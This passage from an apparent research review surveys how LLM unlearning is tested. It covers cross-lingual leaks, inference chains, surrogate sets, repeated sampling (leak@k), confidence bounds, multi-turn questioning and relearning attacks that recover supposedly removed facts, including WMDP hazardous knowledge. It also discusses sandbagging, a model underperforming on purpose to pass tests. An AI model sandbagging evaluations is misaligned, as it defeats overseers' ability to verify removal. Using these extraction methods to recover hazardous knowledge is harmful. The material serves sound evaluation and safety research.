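Lizzo and Heck explain these results by where the facts sit in the weights. Their explanation relies on how UNLEARN works. The researchers first train a set of weight changes on the forget-set material, one layer at a time with the other layers frozen. They restrict each change to a small number of directions in the space of possible weights (a subspace). They do the same for related knowledge that the model should keep, and then strip the overlap out of the forget-set directions. For a forget-set direction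 v and related directions u₁, u₂ and so on, the stripped version is

v′ = v − Σⱼ [(v · uⱼ) ÷ (uⱼ · uⱼ)] uⱼ.

If v is (3, 4) and the only related direction is (1, 0), v′ is (0, 4). The last step subtracts a mixture of the stripped and unstripped changes from the model's weights.

The same procedure can separate the subspace of directions that all the languages share from the remainder specific to each language. When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared subspace, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and stayed useful. When they removed one language's remainder, the model passed in that language but showed little or no forgetting in the others, and it became modestly less useful. They conclude that the model stores a fact mostly in a form common to all languages, with a smaller part tied to each language's script and grammar.

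This is stronger evidence than an overlap between subspaces, because the researchers changed the weights and observed the effect. It also shows how a single-language test can mislead. Removing the remainder for Italian, for example, is enough to pass in Italian, but the fact is only suppressed, since it stays available in Spanish. Removing the shared subspace leaves all the remainders in place, so even if the model passes in seven versions, someone might still be able to use the remainders to rebuild the fact.

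Unlearning the material in several languages at once can solve part of the problem. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned it jointly in every language except one, forgetting in the omitted language improved, whichever language they left out. Forgetting also transferred between languages better in newer models than in their predecessors. Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that the cTOFU results are limited to invented facts and five languages, and come mainly from one method.

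### Why another study found almost no leaks

Gupta and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They translated their 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, then translated them back to check the meaning. One Japanese question failed the check. They put the other 279 to four unlearned models, and 33 of the 1,116 replies (about 3 per cent) counted as leaks. Sixteen of the leaks were in German, eight in Spanish, five in French and four in Chinese, with none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

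Unlike the hostile-prompt experiment, this one had no judge model. A reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score, which measures wording shared with a reference answer, was above 0.3. This is a poor way to compare languages, because a correct reply in Hindi shares hardly any words with a reference answer in English. If the reference answer is also in Hindi, the score depends on the software, since some common ROUGE tools discard non-Latin letters by default. Gupta and colleagues do not specify the language of the reference answers, and they say they did not calibrate the threshold against human judgement. All but four of the leaks were in languages that use the Latin alphabet, as one would expect if the score missed correct answers in other scripts.

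The number of leaks was also nearly identical across unlearning methods. Every method produced four in German, two in Spanish and one in Chinese. All four models may have kept the same few facts, or a few questions may overlap so much with their answers that any reply scores above 0.3.

Gupta and colleagues don't report how well the original model did in each language. The model learned the biographies in English and may never have been able to recite them in Japanese, in which case a leak rate of zero after unlearning doesn't show that unlearning removed anything. The cTOFU results do include the original model, and it differed strongly from the reference model in all five versions in the table, so there was something to forget in each.

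The two studies also measure different things, since forget quality is based on the truth ratio and does not depend on what the model writes. To take invented numbers, suppose someone asks in Hindi what Al-Kuwaiti's father did for a living, and the model gives "florist" a probability of 20 per cent, five wrong occupations 5 per cent each, and "I don't know" 55 per cent. The most likely reply is "I don't know", which would not count as a leak under ROUGE. But the truth ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, because the model still gives the true answer four times the probability of each wrong occupation.

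Both results can therefore be correct. Models may rarely write out the removed facts when someone asks politely in another language, yet still favour those facts in a way that a more persistent user could exploit. The two studies also tested different unlearning methods, since Gupta and colleagues did not test UNLEARN, and Lizzo and Heck did not test SimNPO, AltPO or RMU. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask the original, unlearned and reference models the same questions in each language and have bilingual readers mark the replies. Until then, the 3 per cent figure is weak evidence that unlearning in English works in other languages.

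### Other names and two-step questions

Even a question in English can avoid the words used in the forget set. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn facts about Mark Twain using texts that contain only that name, and a user then asks about Samuel Clemens. To answer, the model has to connect Clemens with Twain and then retrieve the fact. Unlearning that depends on the name "Mark Twain" may not affect this process at all. A wrong answer is harder to interpret because the model may not know that the two are the same man, so the tester needs to confirm that the original model could answer the question under both names.

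Two-step questions have a similar structure. According to TOFU, Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt. A tester could ask which country's literature is honoured by the prize that he won. The model needs two facts:

1. Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt (in the forget set).
2. The Prix Goncourt is a French literary prize (general knowledge that the model should keep).

A model that answers "France" without naming the prize reveals something about the forgotten fact, though its reply shares almost no words with the original answer. France is also a less obvious guess for a Kuwaiti author than Kuwait City was for his birthplace, but a reference model would still sometimes guess it.

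A wrong answer could mean that the model has lost the first fact, or that unlearning has made it worse at combining facts. *Breaking Chains* (2024) offers a useful way to distinguish the two. After erasing single-step facts from two small models, the researchers score single-step and multi-step questions separately on both the forget and retain sets. If multi-step accuracy falls equally on both sets, the model has probably become worse at reasoning in general.

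### Working out a removed fact from what remains

To answer the Prix Goncourt question, the model must still hold the removed fact somewhere. Sometimes a user can recover a fact the model no longer holds, because other facts imply it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano. Asked directly, the model denies it or answers that it doesn't know. But when a user asks what is at the summit, the model answers that there is a crater, and when asked how craters form, it answers that volcanic activity forms them. The user can then conclude that Mount Fuji is a volcano, even if the model never does.

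The conclusion is only probable, since meteorites make craters too. Wei and colleagues therefore avoid fixed rules of deduction and attach a degree of confidence to each fact. They represent what the model knows as a graph, in which each link is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Mount Fuji, has, summit crater). To test whether a target fact is gone, they look for the links that support it:

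1. Starting from the subject of the target, they take nearby entities and relations from a public knowledge base such as Wikidata. This gives a list of candidate facts.
2. They put each candidate to the unlearned model as a question with three options: yes, no or unknown. They adjust the resulting probabilities so that these reflect more accurately how often the model is right.
3. They keep a fact if the model chooses "yes" and its uncertainty is low enough, then repeat the search from the object of that fact, up to a fixed number of steps.
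4. They give the collected facts to a strong language model, which scores how well someone could infer the target from them. They compare its scores with those of human experts.

The third step measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, summed over the three options, with a limit of 1. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and the other two options 5 per cent each, the entropy is 0.57 and the fact goes into the graph. At 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the entropy is 1.37 and the fact stays out. An even split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 1, so facts that the model is hardly sure of can still get into the graph.

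The target counts as unlearned if the inference score is no higher than a chosen limit, γ. An ordinary forgetting test is the special case in which the graph contains only the target. Wei and colleagues report that ordinary tests overestimate forgetting, and that even related facts to which the model assigns low confidence can help rebuild the target.

The judge in this test should reason only from the facts in the graph, but a strong language model has already learned from its training data that Mount Fuji is a volcano. Agreement with human experts is some evidence that the judge uses only the graph, but most experts also know this fact already. Testing the judge on invented people and places would show more clearly whether it is reasoning from the graph.

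*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the same kind of graph to decide what else a developer should remove. It scores a chain of facts by its least certain link, because a user needs every link to reach the conclusion. If the model's confidence is 90 per cent that Mount Fuji has a crater and 70 per cent that volcanic activity forms craters, the chain scores 0.7. This score is cautious because the probability that both facts are right can't exceed the lower of the two.

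Weakening one link is therefore enough to break a chain, but each link is a fact that somebody may want to keep. The developer could remove the model's knowledge of Mount Fuji's crater, or some basic geology, and would then have to deal with any other chains that lead to the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues mention a company's chief executive, whose position a user could infer from signed decisions, board meetings or reports of who runs the operations. Removing all of that would also remove much harmless information about the company.

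Whether the developer has to prevent this deduction depends on what they promised. It would also be possible with a model retrained without the documents that call Mount Fuji a volcano, so the deduction is a failure only if the developer promised to make the fact itself unavailable. That stricter promise is implicit in Wei and colleagues' limit γ, which is a fixed number with nothing subtracted for what a reference model would reveal.

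### Text derived from the forget set

New text that draws on the forget set without repeating it is further removed from that set. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) start with fan fiction in *The Erasure Illusion*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel, "Book X". They scored sentences from its fan fiction with Min-K%, which uses the least probable tokens in a passage to estimate whether a model saw that passage in training.

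Jia and colleagues measured how far each fan-fiction sentence lay from Book X in the model's embedding space, where each text is a list of numbers and texts that the model processes similarly lie close together. Sentences further from Book X appeared less forgotten. The researchers take this as a sign that the metric is unreliable, since the fan fiction builds on the novel throughout. But they had also fine-tuned the model on the fan fiction and had not unlearned it, so a metric that detects training text should have detected it.

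Their main experiment avoids this difficulty by generating new sentences, which they call a surrogate set. It needs only the original model and the forget set:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone. Anything that becomes more probable in this copy is something the model can learn from the forget set.
2. They compute an embedding for every forget-set sentence.
3. They have the original model write a continuation of a forget-set sentence.
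4. They alter the tokens of this text to push its embedding away from those of the forget set, using a search technique adapted from automated attacks on chatbots.
5. They have the text rephrased into natural language. Each next word comes from a weighted mixture of the two models' probabilities, with more weight on the fine-tuned copy, so the wording leans towards what the forget set taught. They repeat the fourth and fifth steps several times.
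6. They keep the final sentence only if it passes three filters. Fine-tuning must have raised its probability by more than it did for the bottom quarter of forget-set sentences. It must be at least as fluent as the bottom quarter of those sentences, judged by its probability under the original model. And its average distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set must be at least 1.5 times what is typical within the forget set.

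A set of 100 such sentences is enough because the aim is to find counterexamples, not to cover everything a model could learn from the forget set.

Jia and colleagues applied this to three models and three forget sets: Book X, toxic online comments, and the biology texts that accompany WMDP. They unlearned each set from each model, once with NPO and once with RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models. For each of these models, they used seven metrics to compare the average score on the surrogate set with the average on the forget set. They called the two averages inconsistent if they differed by more than half a standard deviation, which happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1 per cent). Chance is unlikely to explain this, since two random samples of 100 sentences would typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations.

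In 68 of the 77 inconsistent comparisons, the surrogate sentences appeared less forgotten than the forget set, which is the failure Jia and colleagues were looking for. In the other nine, they appeared more forgotten. Eight of those nine came from a single metric, which divides a sentence's likelihood by a measure of how compressible the sentence is. The scores were inconsistent in 38 of 42 comparisons for the novel, but only 22 of 42 for the biology texts and 17 of 42 for the comments.

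It is less clear whether the surrogate sentences contain knowledge from the forget set. A sentence can become more probable after fine-tuning on a fantasy novel because it shares a fact with the novel, or just because it sounds like fantasy. Jia and colleagues checked whether the subject matter overlapped. Sorting by vocabulary put 87 per cent of the surrogate sentences for Book X into the novel's five largest topics. A second method, based on embeddings, classed 63 per cent as belonging to none of its topics, which Jia and colleagues suggest is because they had deliberately pushed the embeddings apart. When they added the retained novels for comparison, 90 per cent of the surrogate sentences fell into topics dominated by Book X. The sentences are therefore probably related to the book, but this doesn't show that they contain facts from it.

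A reference model never trained on Book X would help here too. Several of the metrics count a sentence as less forgotten when the model assigns it a higher probability. The surrogate sentences are fluent text written by a language model, so the reference model might assign them equally high probabilities. Jia and colleagues leave out metrics that need a retrained model because retraining takes too much compute. Book X, though, appeared after Llama 3's original training ended. They could therefore have made a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of Llama 3 without the novel or its fan fiction. If that copy gave the surrogate sentences similar scores, the difference between the two sets would not be evidence of retained knowledge.

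Jia and colleagues also reject as "fundamentally flawed" the objection that the developer promised to remove only the forget set, which by design excludes the surrogate sentences. They argue that language models generalise from what they read, so a text's influence goes beyond its exact words, and that people who ask for removal on legal or ethical grounds often want the derived knowledge removed too. Responding to a further objection, that the unlearning methods may be at fault and not the metrics, they say a good metric should take the worst result across the forget set and related text.

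Their reply is convincing for hazardous knowledge, where a model that has forgotten the sentences but kept the skill is still dangerous. It is weaker for a novel, because a publisher may only want the model to stop reproducing the book, whereas Jia and colleagues say many applications implicitly expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it too. For personal data they largely concede the point. They first list compliance with data protection law among the cases where derived knowledge matters, but later say surrogate sets are unnecessary when the aim is to delete exact data points, such as personally identifiable information. They also say their procedure can only discredit a metric, so consistent scores on the two sets would not show that a metric is sound.

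## Asking the same question many times

A deployed chatbot rarely gives the same reply twice, so a user may also recover unlearned information by repeating the same question. Many forgetting tests record only one reply per question, so they will usually miss a fact that appears once in a hundred replies.

### One reply out of many possible ones

Testers commonly use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so produces the same reply every time. Deployed systems usually sample, drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the draw. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Top-p restricts the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. If top-p is 0.2 and the most probable token has a probability of 30 per cent, that token is the only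 candidate, so sampling at this setting is often almost the same as greedy decoding.

Suppose an unlearned model names Kuwait City as Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace in 1 per cent of its sampled replies. Greedy decoding will almost certainly produce something else. But a user who samples 100 independent replies has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing Kuwait City at least once, because the probability that all 100 omit it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

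Unlearning can create small leaks of this kind. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of the trained answer raises the probability of others, because probabilities must add up to one. The increase tends to go to answers that were already likely, including rephrasings of the same fact. Picking one unlikely token can then be enough to bring out the forgotten answer. In *Leak@k* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues drew 500 replies to a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which the model was supposed to have forgotten. After the pound sign, the first correct digit had an average probability of about 18 per cent, and later parts of the price averaged 64 to 86 per cent. These averages seem to come from only two leaking replies, so the exact figures mean little.

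### The leak@k score

Reisizadeh and colleagues score each reply from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak) and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

the expected highest score among k independent replies to the same question. If the score can only be 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the k replies leaks.

A tester could generate k replies and take the highest score, which is correct on average but noisy. The researchers instead generate n = 200 replies and average the highest score over every possible selection of k of them. If c of the n replies leaked, the estimate is

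1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections that contain no leak. With k = 128, one leak in 200 replies gives an estimate of 64 per cent, and two give 87 per cent. For graded scores, the researchers apply the same formula at each threshold between 0 and 1 and add up the results.

The estimate for a single question is therefore coarse, but the average over TOFU's 400 questions is stable. When the sampling was repeated 25 times with new random draws, the average had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points at k = 128. However, a high k magnifies any scoring errors, as does REBEL's long search.

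### TOFU results with and without the reference model

For TOFU, the researchers used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and scored replies with a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The small model correctly gave a score of 0 to a reply that called Carmen Montenegro a fantasy writer, although the reply's ROUGE-L score was 0.8.

The table gives the percentage of forget-set questions that leaked under greedy decoding, followed by leak@k estimates with temperature and top-p both set to 1. The last column is the average score on questions the model should still answer. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as nested goals, LoUK is a method that trains relatively few parameters, and PMC repeatedly trains the model on its own preferred replies.

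| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 | 36.9 |
| Reference | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Gradient difference | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| LoUK | – | 4.9 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 60.2 | 37.7 |
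| PMC | – | 1.0 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| RULE with gradient difference | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 39.7 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. NPO's rise from 21 to 75 per cent does not by itself show this, because the reference model, which was never trained on the authors to be forgotten, also rises from 17 to 62 per cent. The reference model must be guessing, or the scorer must be accepting some wrong replies. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the reference model at every k tested, so this experiment gives no evidence that they retained anything.

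NPO leaks more than the reference model, by about 4 points with one reply and 12 points with 128. Gradient difference leaks 21 points more than the reference model with 128 replies. These gaps are good evidence of retained facts, but greedy decoding had already shown most of the difference. With greedy decoding, NPO leaked 11 points more than the reference model and gradient difference leaked 21 points more. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* treats greedy decoding as the stricter test, which is defensible on these averages.

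The averages don't show how individual questions change. For a model whose figures match NPO's, 81 per cent of the questions did not leak under greedy decoding, but 10.7 per cent of the sampled replies to them did. The other 19 per cent leaked under greedy decoding, but in only 62.4 per cent of sampled replies. These changes nearly cancel, so the average leak rate only rises from 19 per cent under greedy decoding to 20.5 per cent under sampling. The 10.7 per cent would matter to someone whose birthplace is among the "safe" answers, although part of it is presumably guessing here too.

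A tester has to draw as many replies from the reference model as from the unlearned one, because extra attempts alone raise the leak rate, which is the chance that at least one reply gives the right answer. If two identical models each give the right answer 1 per cent of the time, and the tester asks one of them 100 times and the other once, their leak rates are 63 and 1 per cent.

More attempts can make the comparison less informative. If the unlearned model gives the right answer in 2 per cent of replies and the reference model in 1 per cent, their chances of giving at least one right answer in 100 attempts are 87 and 63 per cent. After 500 attempts, both chances exceed 99 per cent. On TOFU, the gap between the original and reference models begins to narrow in the same way, peaking at 28 points at k = 32 and falling to 26 at k = 128.

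Repeating a question in altered forms needs the same control. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images, and counted the questions that a model got wrong in the original option order but right in every reordering. In one setting, the unlearned models did this on 13 per cent of forget-set questions, which could be mistaken for hidden knowledge, but the retrained model did it on 26 per cent. Results varied between settings, and in one supplementary experiment the rate was 25 per cent for the unlearned models and 6 per cent for the retrained model.

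### Training against the leaks

RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, uses sampling during unlearning. After an initial round with an ordinary method, it proceeds as follows:

1. It samples 20 replies to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
2. It adds the leaking replies to the forget set and the correct retain-set replies to the retain set.
3. It unlearns again on the enlarged sets, then repeats the whole cycle twice more.

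On TOFU this takes about two hours, versus ten minutes for the initial round. RULE lowers leak@128 to 4.1 per cent, equivalent to about 16 of the 400 questions, and the model does slightly better than the original on retained questions. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the leakage result by describing it as "no information leakage".

A bigger problem is that RULE trained on the test's 400 questions and selected replies with the test's scorer. Its low score shows that the model has learned to avoid giving replies this scorer accepts to these exact questions. It may do worse on paraphrased questions. The model also fails the two-sided standard because its score is far below the reference model's 62.2 per cent, although it easily meets an upper limit on leakage.

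RULE's improvement is smaller on MUSE, a benchmark that asks models to forget real texts, in this case BBC news articles. The researchers checked that RULE's training questions did not overlap with the 100 test questions, and scored each reply by how much of the short correct answer it contained. Between k = 1 and k = 128, the average highest score rose from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO and from 0.15 to 0.68 for RULE. RULE started from the BLUR-NPO model, so it lowered the score at k = 128 by 0.11, while accuracy on retained questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The model and the unlearning loss also differ from those used for TOFU, but a smaller improvement would be expected if training on the test questions had made RULE's TOFU result look better than it should.

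### One right answer among many wrong ones

In one MUSE example, the fact to be unlearned is that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, became route 669. The reference model, trained without the article reporting this change, gave the right number in at least one of 64 replies. In another example, it correctly said that Vodafone would cut 11,000 jobs. It may have guessed the figure or learned it from other text. A user who collected all those replies would also have many wrong numbers.

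A single correct reply should count as a leak if the user can recognise it as correct. Someone trying to recover a password can test every candidate, so one correct reply in 128 is enough to reveal it, and leak@k is the right measure. Someone who wants to know where a private person was born often has no way to check, so it matters more whether the right answer appears clearly more often than the wrong ones. The user will probably believe Kuwait City if it appears in 12 of 100 replies and no other city appears in more than 4, but will learn very little if it appears once among 60 different cities. A tester can measure this by comparing how often the correct answer and the most common wrong answer appear, in both the unlearned and the reference model.

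Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, since someone picking at random from four options has a 90 per cent chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model unlearned with RMU on WMDP, a four-option test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and found that its accuracy rose with the number of attempts, k, when top-p was high. Guessing could explain this rise. They also had the model answer without options and used a judge model to check for leakage, which was almost absent when sampling randomness was low and greater when it was high. This is somewhat better evidence that the knowledge remained, although they had no reference model for WMDP.

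The accuracy of the model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26 per cent on WMDP however often the researchers asked. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model preferred it 94 per cent of the time, and its free-text replies were often gibberish. They call this over-forgetting, but also say it shows that NPO effectively removes the knowledge. A different kind of questioning makes it doubtful that the knowledge was removed.

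### How many clean replies are enough

If a model leaks with probability p per reply, the probability that n independent replies contain no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no leaks, they can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The upper limit on p is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. So 300 replies without a leak support the claim that the model leaks in fewer than 1 per cent of replies. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies without a leak.

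Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a bound that also works when some replies do leak. With s leaks in n replies, the upper limit on the leak probability is

B(1 − α; s + 1, n − s),

the point below which a share 1 − α of a beta distribution with those two parameters lies. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard result in statistics, and it holds with a confidence of at least 1 − α. The researchers mostly use 1,024 replies and α = 0.01. At those settings, no leaks would give a limit of 0.45 per cent and ten leaks a limit of about 2 per cent.

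They applied it to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, counting a reply as a leak if it contained a keyword from the correct answer. Greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had succeeded, but the upper limit was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. With 1,024 replies, an upper limit of 10 per cent means that about 8 per cent contained a keyword, so the high limits reflect actual leaks rather than just a small sample. The comparison again lacks a model that was never trained on the books.

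For graded scores, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability of exceeding any score x by the observed share of replies above x plus √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n). With 1,024 replies and α = 0.01, the added term is 4.7 percentage points. So even if no reply scores above x, the bound is 4.7 per cent, about ten times the limit from the yes-or-no bound. It is looser because it covers every threshold at once. A tester who fixes a single threshold in advance can treat each reply as a leak or not and get the tighter limit.

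NPO+ENT, a proposed remedy for leakage, trains the model to vary its replies to forget-set questions less, so that sampling produces little that greedy decoding would not produce. It reduced the spread of scores in the experiments that introduced it, which used a different model. It did not help in the leak@k test on TOFU, where its leak@128 was 76.4 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for plain NPO.

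Each of these limits applies only to one question, one model and one sampling setting. The setting matters a great deal. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it grew clearly when top-p was 1 and the temperature was only 0.2. A limit measured at a provider's cautious setting therefore does not apply to someone who has the weights and can choose a different setting.

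Testing more questions also raises the number of replies needed for each one. If a tester sets a 95 per cent limit for each of 400 questions, about 20 of the limits could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that all 400 hold, the tester needs a limit of about 9/n for a clean question. Supporting a claim of "below 1 per cent" then takes about 900 clean replies per question, or 360,000 in all.

### Questions nobody tested

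Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only fixed inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that one wording in 10,000 draws out a removed fact half the time. A test of 100 randomly chosen wordings would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a wording, however many replies the tester samples for each. A service that receives a million questions about the fact would get about 100 with such a wording and leak the fact about 50 times.

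Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate this risk from a small test. If question i produces the unwanted output with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one such output across n questions is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk usually comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least that high. The points tend to lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. In most experiments they calculated the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model, because measuring very small probabilities by sampling would take far too long.

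Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of tests on misuse. That is a wide margin for certifying a leak rate, but it is far better than assuming that unseen questions are as safe as the tested ones. The tests used Claude models that had not undergone unlearning. The forecasts also assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so they would not cover a user who asks in Hindi when the test was in English.

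### A user who learns from the replies

In repeated sampling, each attempt starts afresh, whereas real users read a reply and then decide what to ask next. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested a simple form of this follow-up questioning on WMDP's biology questions. When an unlearned model chose a wrong option, they told it so, excluded that option and asked again.

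Only three options remain after the feedback, so chance accuracy on the second attempt is 33 per cent. After unlearning with NPO, Zephyr got 59 per cent of its second attempts right and Llama 3 got 60 per cent. With RMU, the figures were only 35 and 37 per cent. A model that never learned the hazardous material might also beat chance using general biology, and Pan and Wang do not report results for a model retrained without that material. Even so, 60 per cent is hard to explain without retained knowledge.

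Simple repetition would probably have missed this in Zephyr. When the researchers only asked the NPO model to reconsider, without telling it whether it was right, it changed about 1 per cent of its answers, and its accuracy stayed at 25 per cent. Reisizadeh and colleagues found a similarly flat 26 per cent for NPO on the same benchmark, also with Zephyr. The two teams may have used different NPO settings, so their models may not be equivalent. But a flat score under repeated sampling is clearly weak evidence of removal, because a model can keep choosing a wrong letter and still choose the right answer once that letter is unavailable.

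A 3/n limit does not cover adaptive users in general, because the leak probability changes with each question they choose. A tester can instead fix the questioner's whole strategy in advance, run it in separate conversations and count each conversation as one attempt. If 300 conversations produce no leak, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the strategy succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. This result does not apply to a user with a better strategy.

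## Teaching back part of the removed material and testing the rest

Every test so far has varied the questions and left the unlearned model unchanged. A tester who finds no leak may just not have asked the right question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reduce this problem by changing the model. They fine-tune it on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then test it on the rest. If the model answers correctly about facts it wasn't retrained on, those facts were probably still in its weights.

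### Two sets of unrelated facts

The test has four steps:

1. Choose facts that the original model knows and that give no help in guessing one another. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Deeb and Roger call the third step retraining on T, or RTT. Their facts include that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the first does not help anyone date the second. If a model can date Pac-Man only after training on Juan Carlos's accession and other unrelated events, the date must already have been in its weights. Facts about a single TOFU author would be less suitable, because a model that relearns that Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt can better guess the language he writes in.

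Their definition of removal is stricter than the test itself. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a substitute. High accuracy shows that the weights still carry information about the answers. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a different attack might have recovered more.

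A model can pass an ordinary question-and-answer test by refusing to answer or choosing wrong options whenever a certain topic comes up. This is harder under RTT, because training on T rewards correct answers on that topic and so tends to undo any general habit of withholding them. T and V look alike because they are split at random, so the habit is likely to weaken for both. To pass with the facts still in its weights, a model would have to block each fact separately or resist fine-tuning altogether. Roger's blog post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* therefore describes the test as relatively robust to sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose.

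### What came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They used four datasets:

- Years contains the dates of major events in the twentieth century.
- MMLU contains exam questions, which they sorted into ten subject groups with little in common. Whole groups went into T or V.
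- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security. A strict filter removed duplicates and questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs random names with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

V had 157 questions and T had 628. The researchers unlearned the facts from plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, so a model could not pass the test by forgetting only one format. They set the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent.

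Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT by that of the original model after the same retraining. For the three datasets of facts from the model's original training (pretraining), the rate was above 88 per cent with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 per cent and the unlearned one 62, the recovery rate would be 89 per cent, but a model that knew nothing would score 25 and have a rate of 36 per cent. Subtracting 25 from both scores gives 82 per cent, so most of the knowledge would still have returned. Accuracy on V after RTT was still high even when they applied RMU so strongly on Years that accuracy on retained material fell to 25 per cent.

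The results differed on Random Birthdays, where RMU still had a high recovery rate but the other two methods had rates below 35 per cent. That is about what a model with no knowledge would get if the original answered nearly everything correctly. An earlier version of the paper had reported recovery here too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, some names were found to have two different birthdays, and correcting this reversed the result.

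Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to undo than those from pretraining. If so, TOFU may make unlearning look more reliable than it is, because models learn all of its facts through fine-tuning. They have seen this in only one dataset, though.

They also used the birthdays to confirm that the test can detect hidden facts and does not create them where there are none. A model that had never seen the birthdays, fine-tuned on T, scored 31.2 per cent on V. This was the best of several runs, and chance typically moves a score on 157 questions by about 3 points, so the figure is compatible with guessing. For the opposite check, they needed a model that certainly still held the facts, so they taught one the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell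 to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82 per cent on the others. RTT raised accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83 per cent.

### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had already recovered facts using a less clean split between the material taught back and the material tested. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten TOFU authors. They then fine-tuned it on forget-set answers that left out one book by each author, and tested whether it would name that book. The relearning text for Al-Kuwaiti mentioned his *Promise by the Seine* but never *Le Petit Sultan*. Asked to name another of his books, the unlearned model made up a title, "Tensor Law", while the relearned model answered *Le Petit Sultan*. A model is very unlikely to guess the title of a fictional book, so this is good evidence that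 unlearning had not removed it, even without a reference model.

The success rate was above 70 per cent after light unlearning and fell as unlearning went further. On TOFU, it also dropped after 40 steps of relearning, so more relearning did not always help. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used only a tenth of its forget set for relearning, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose from zero to over 60 per cent in the worst case. The two parts had no questions in common, but this does not guarantee that they were independent.

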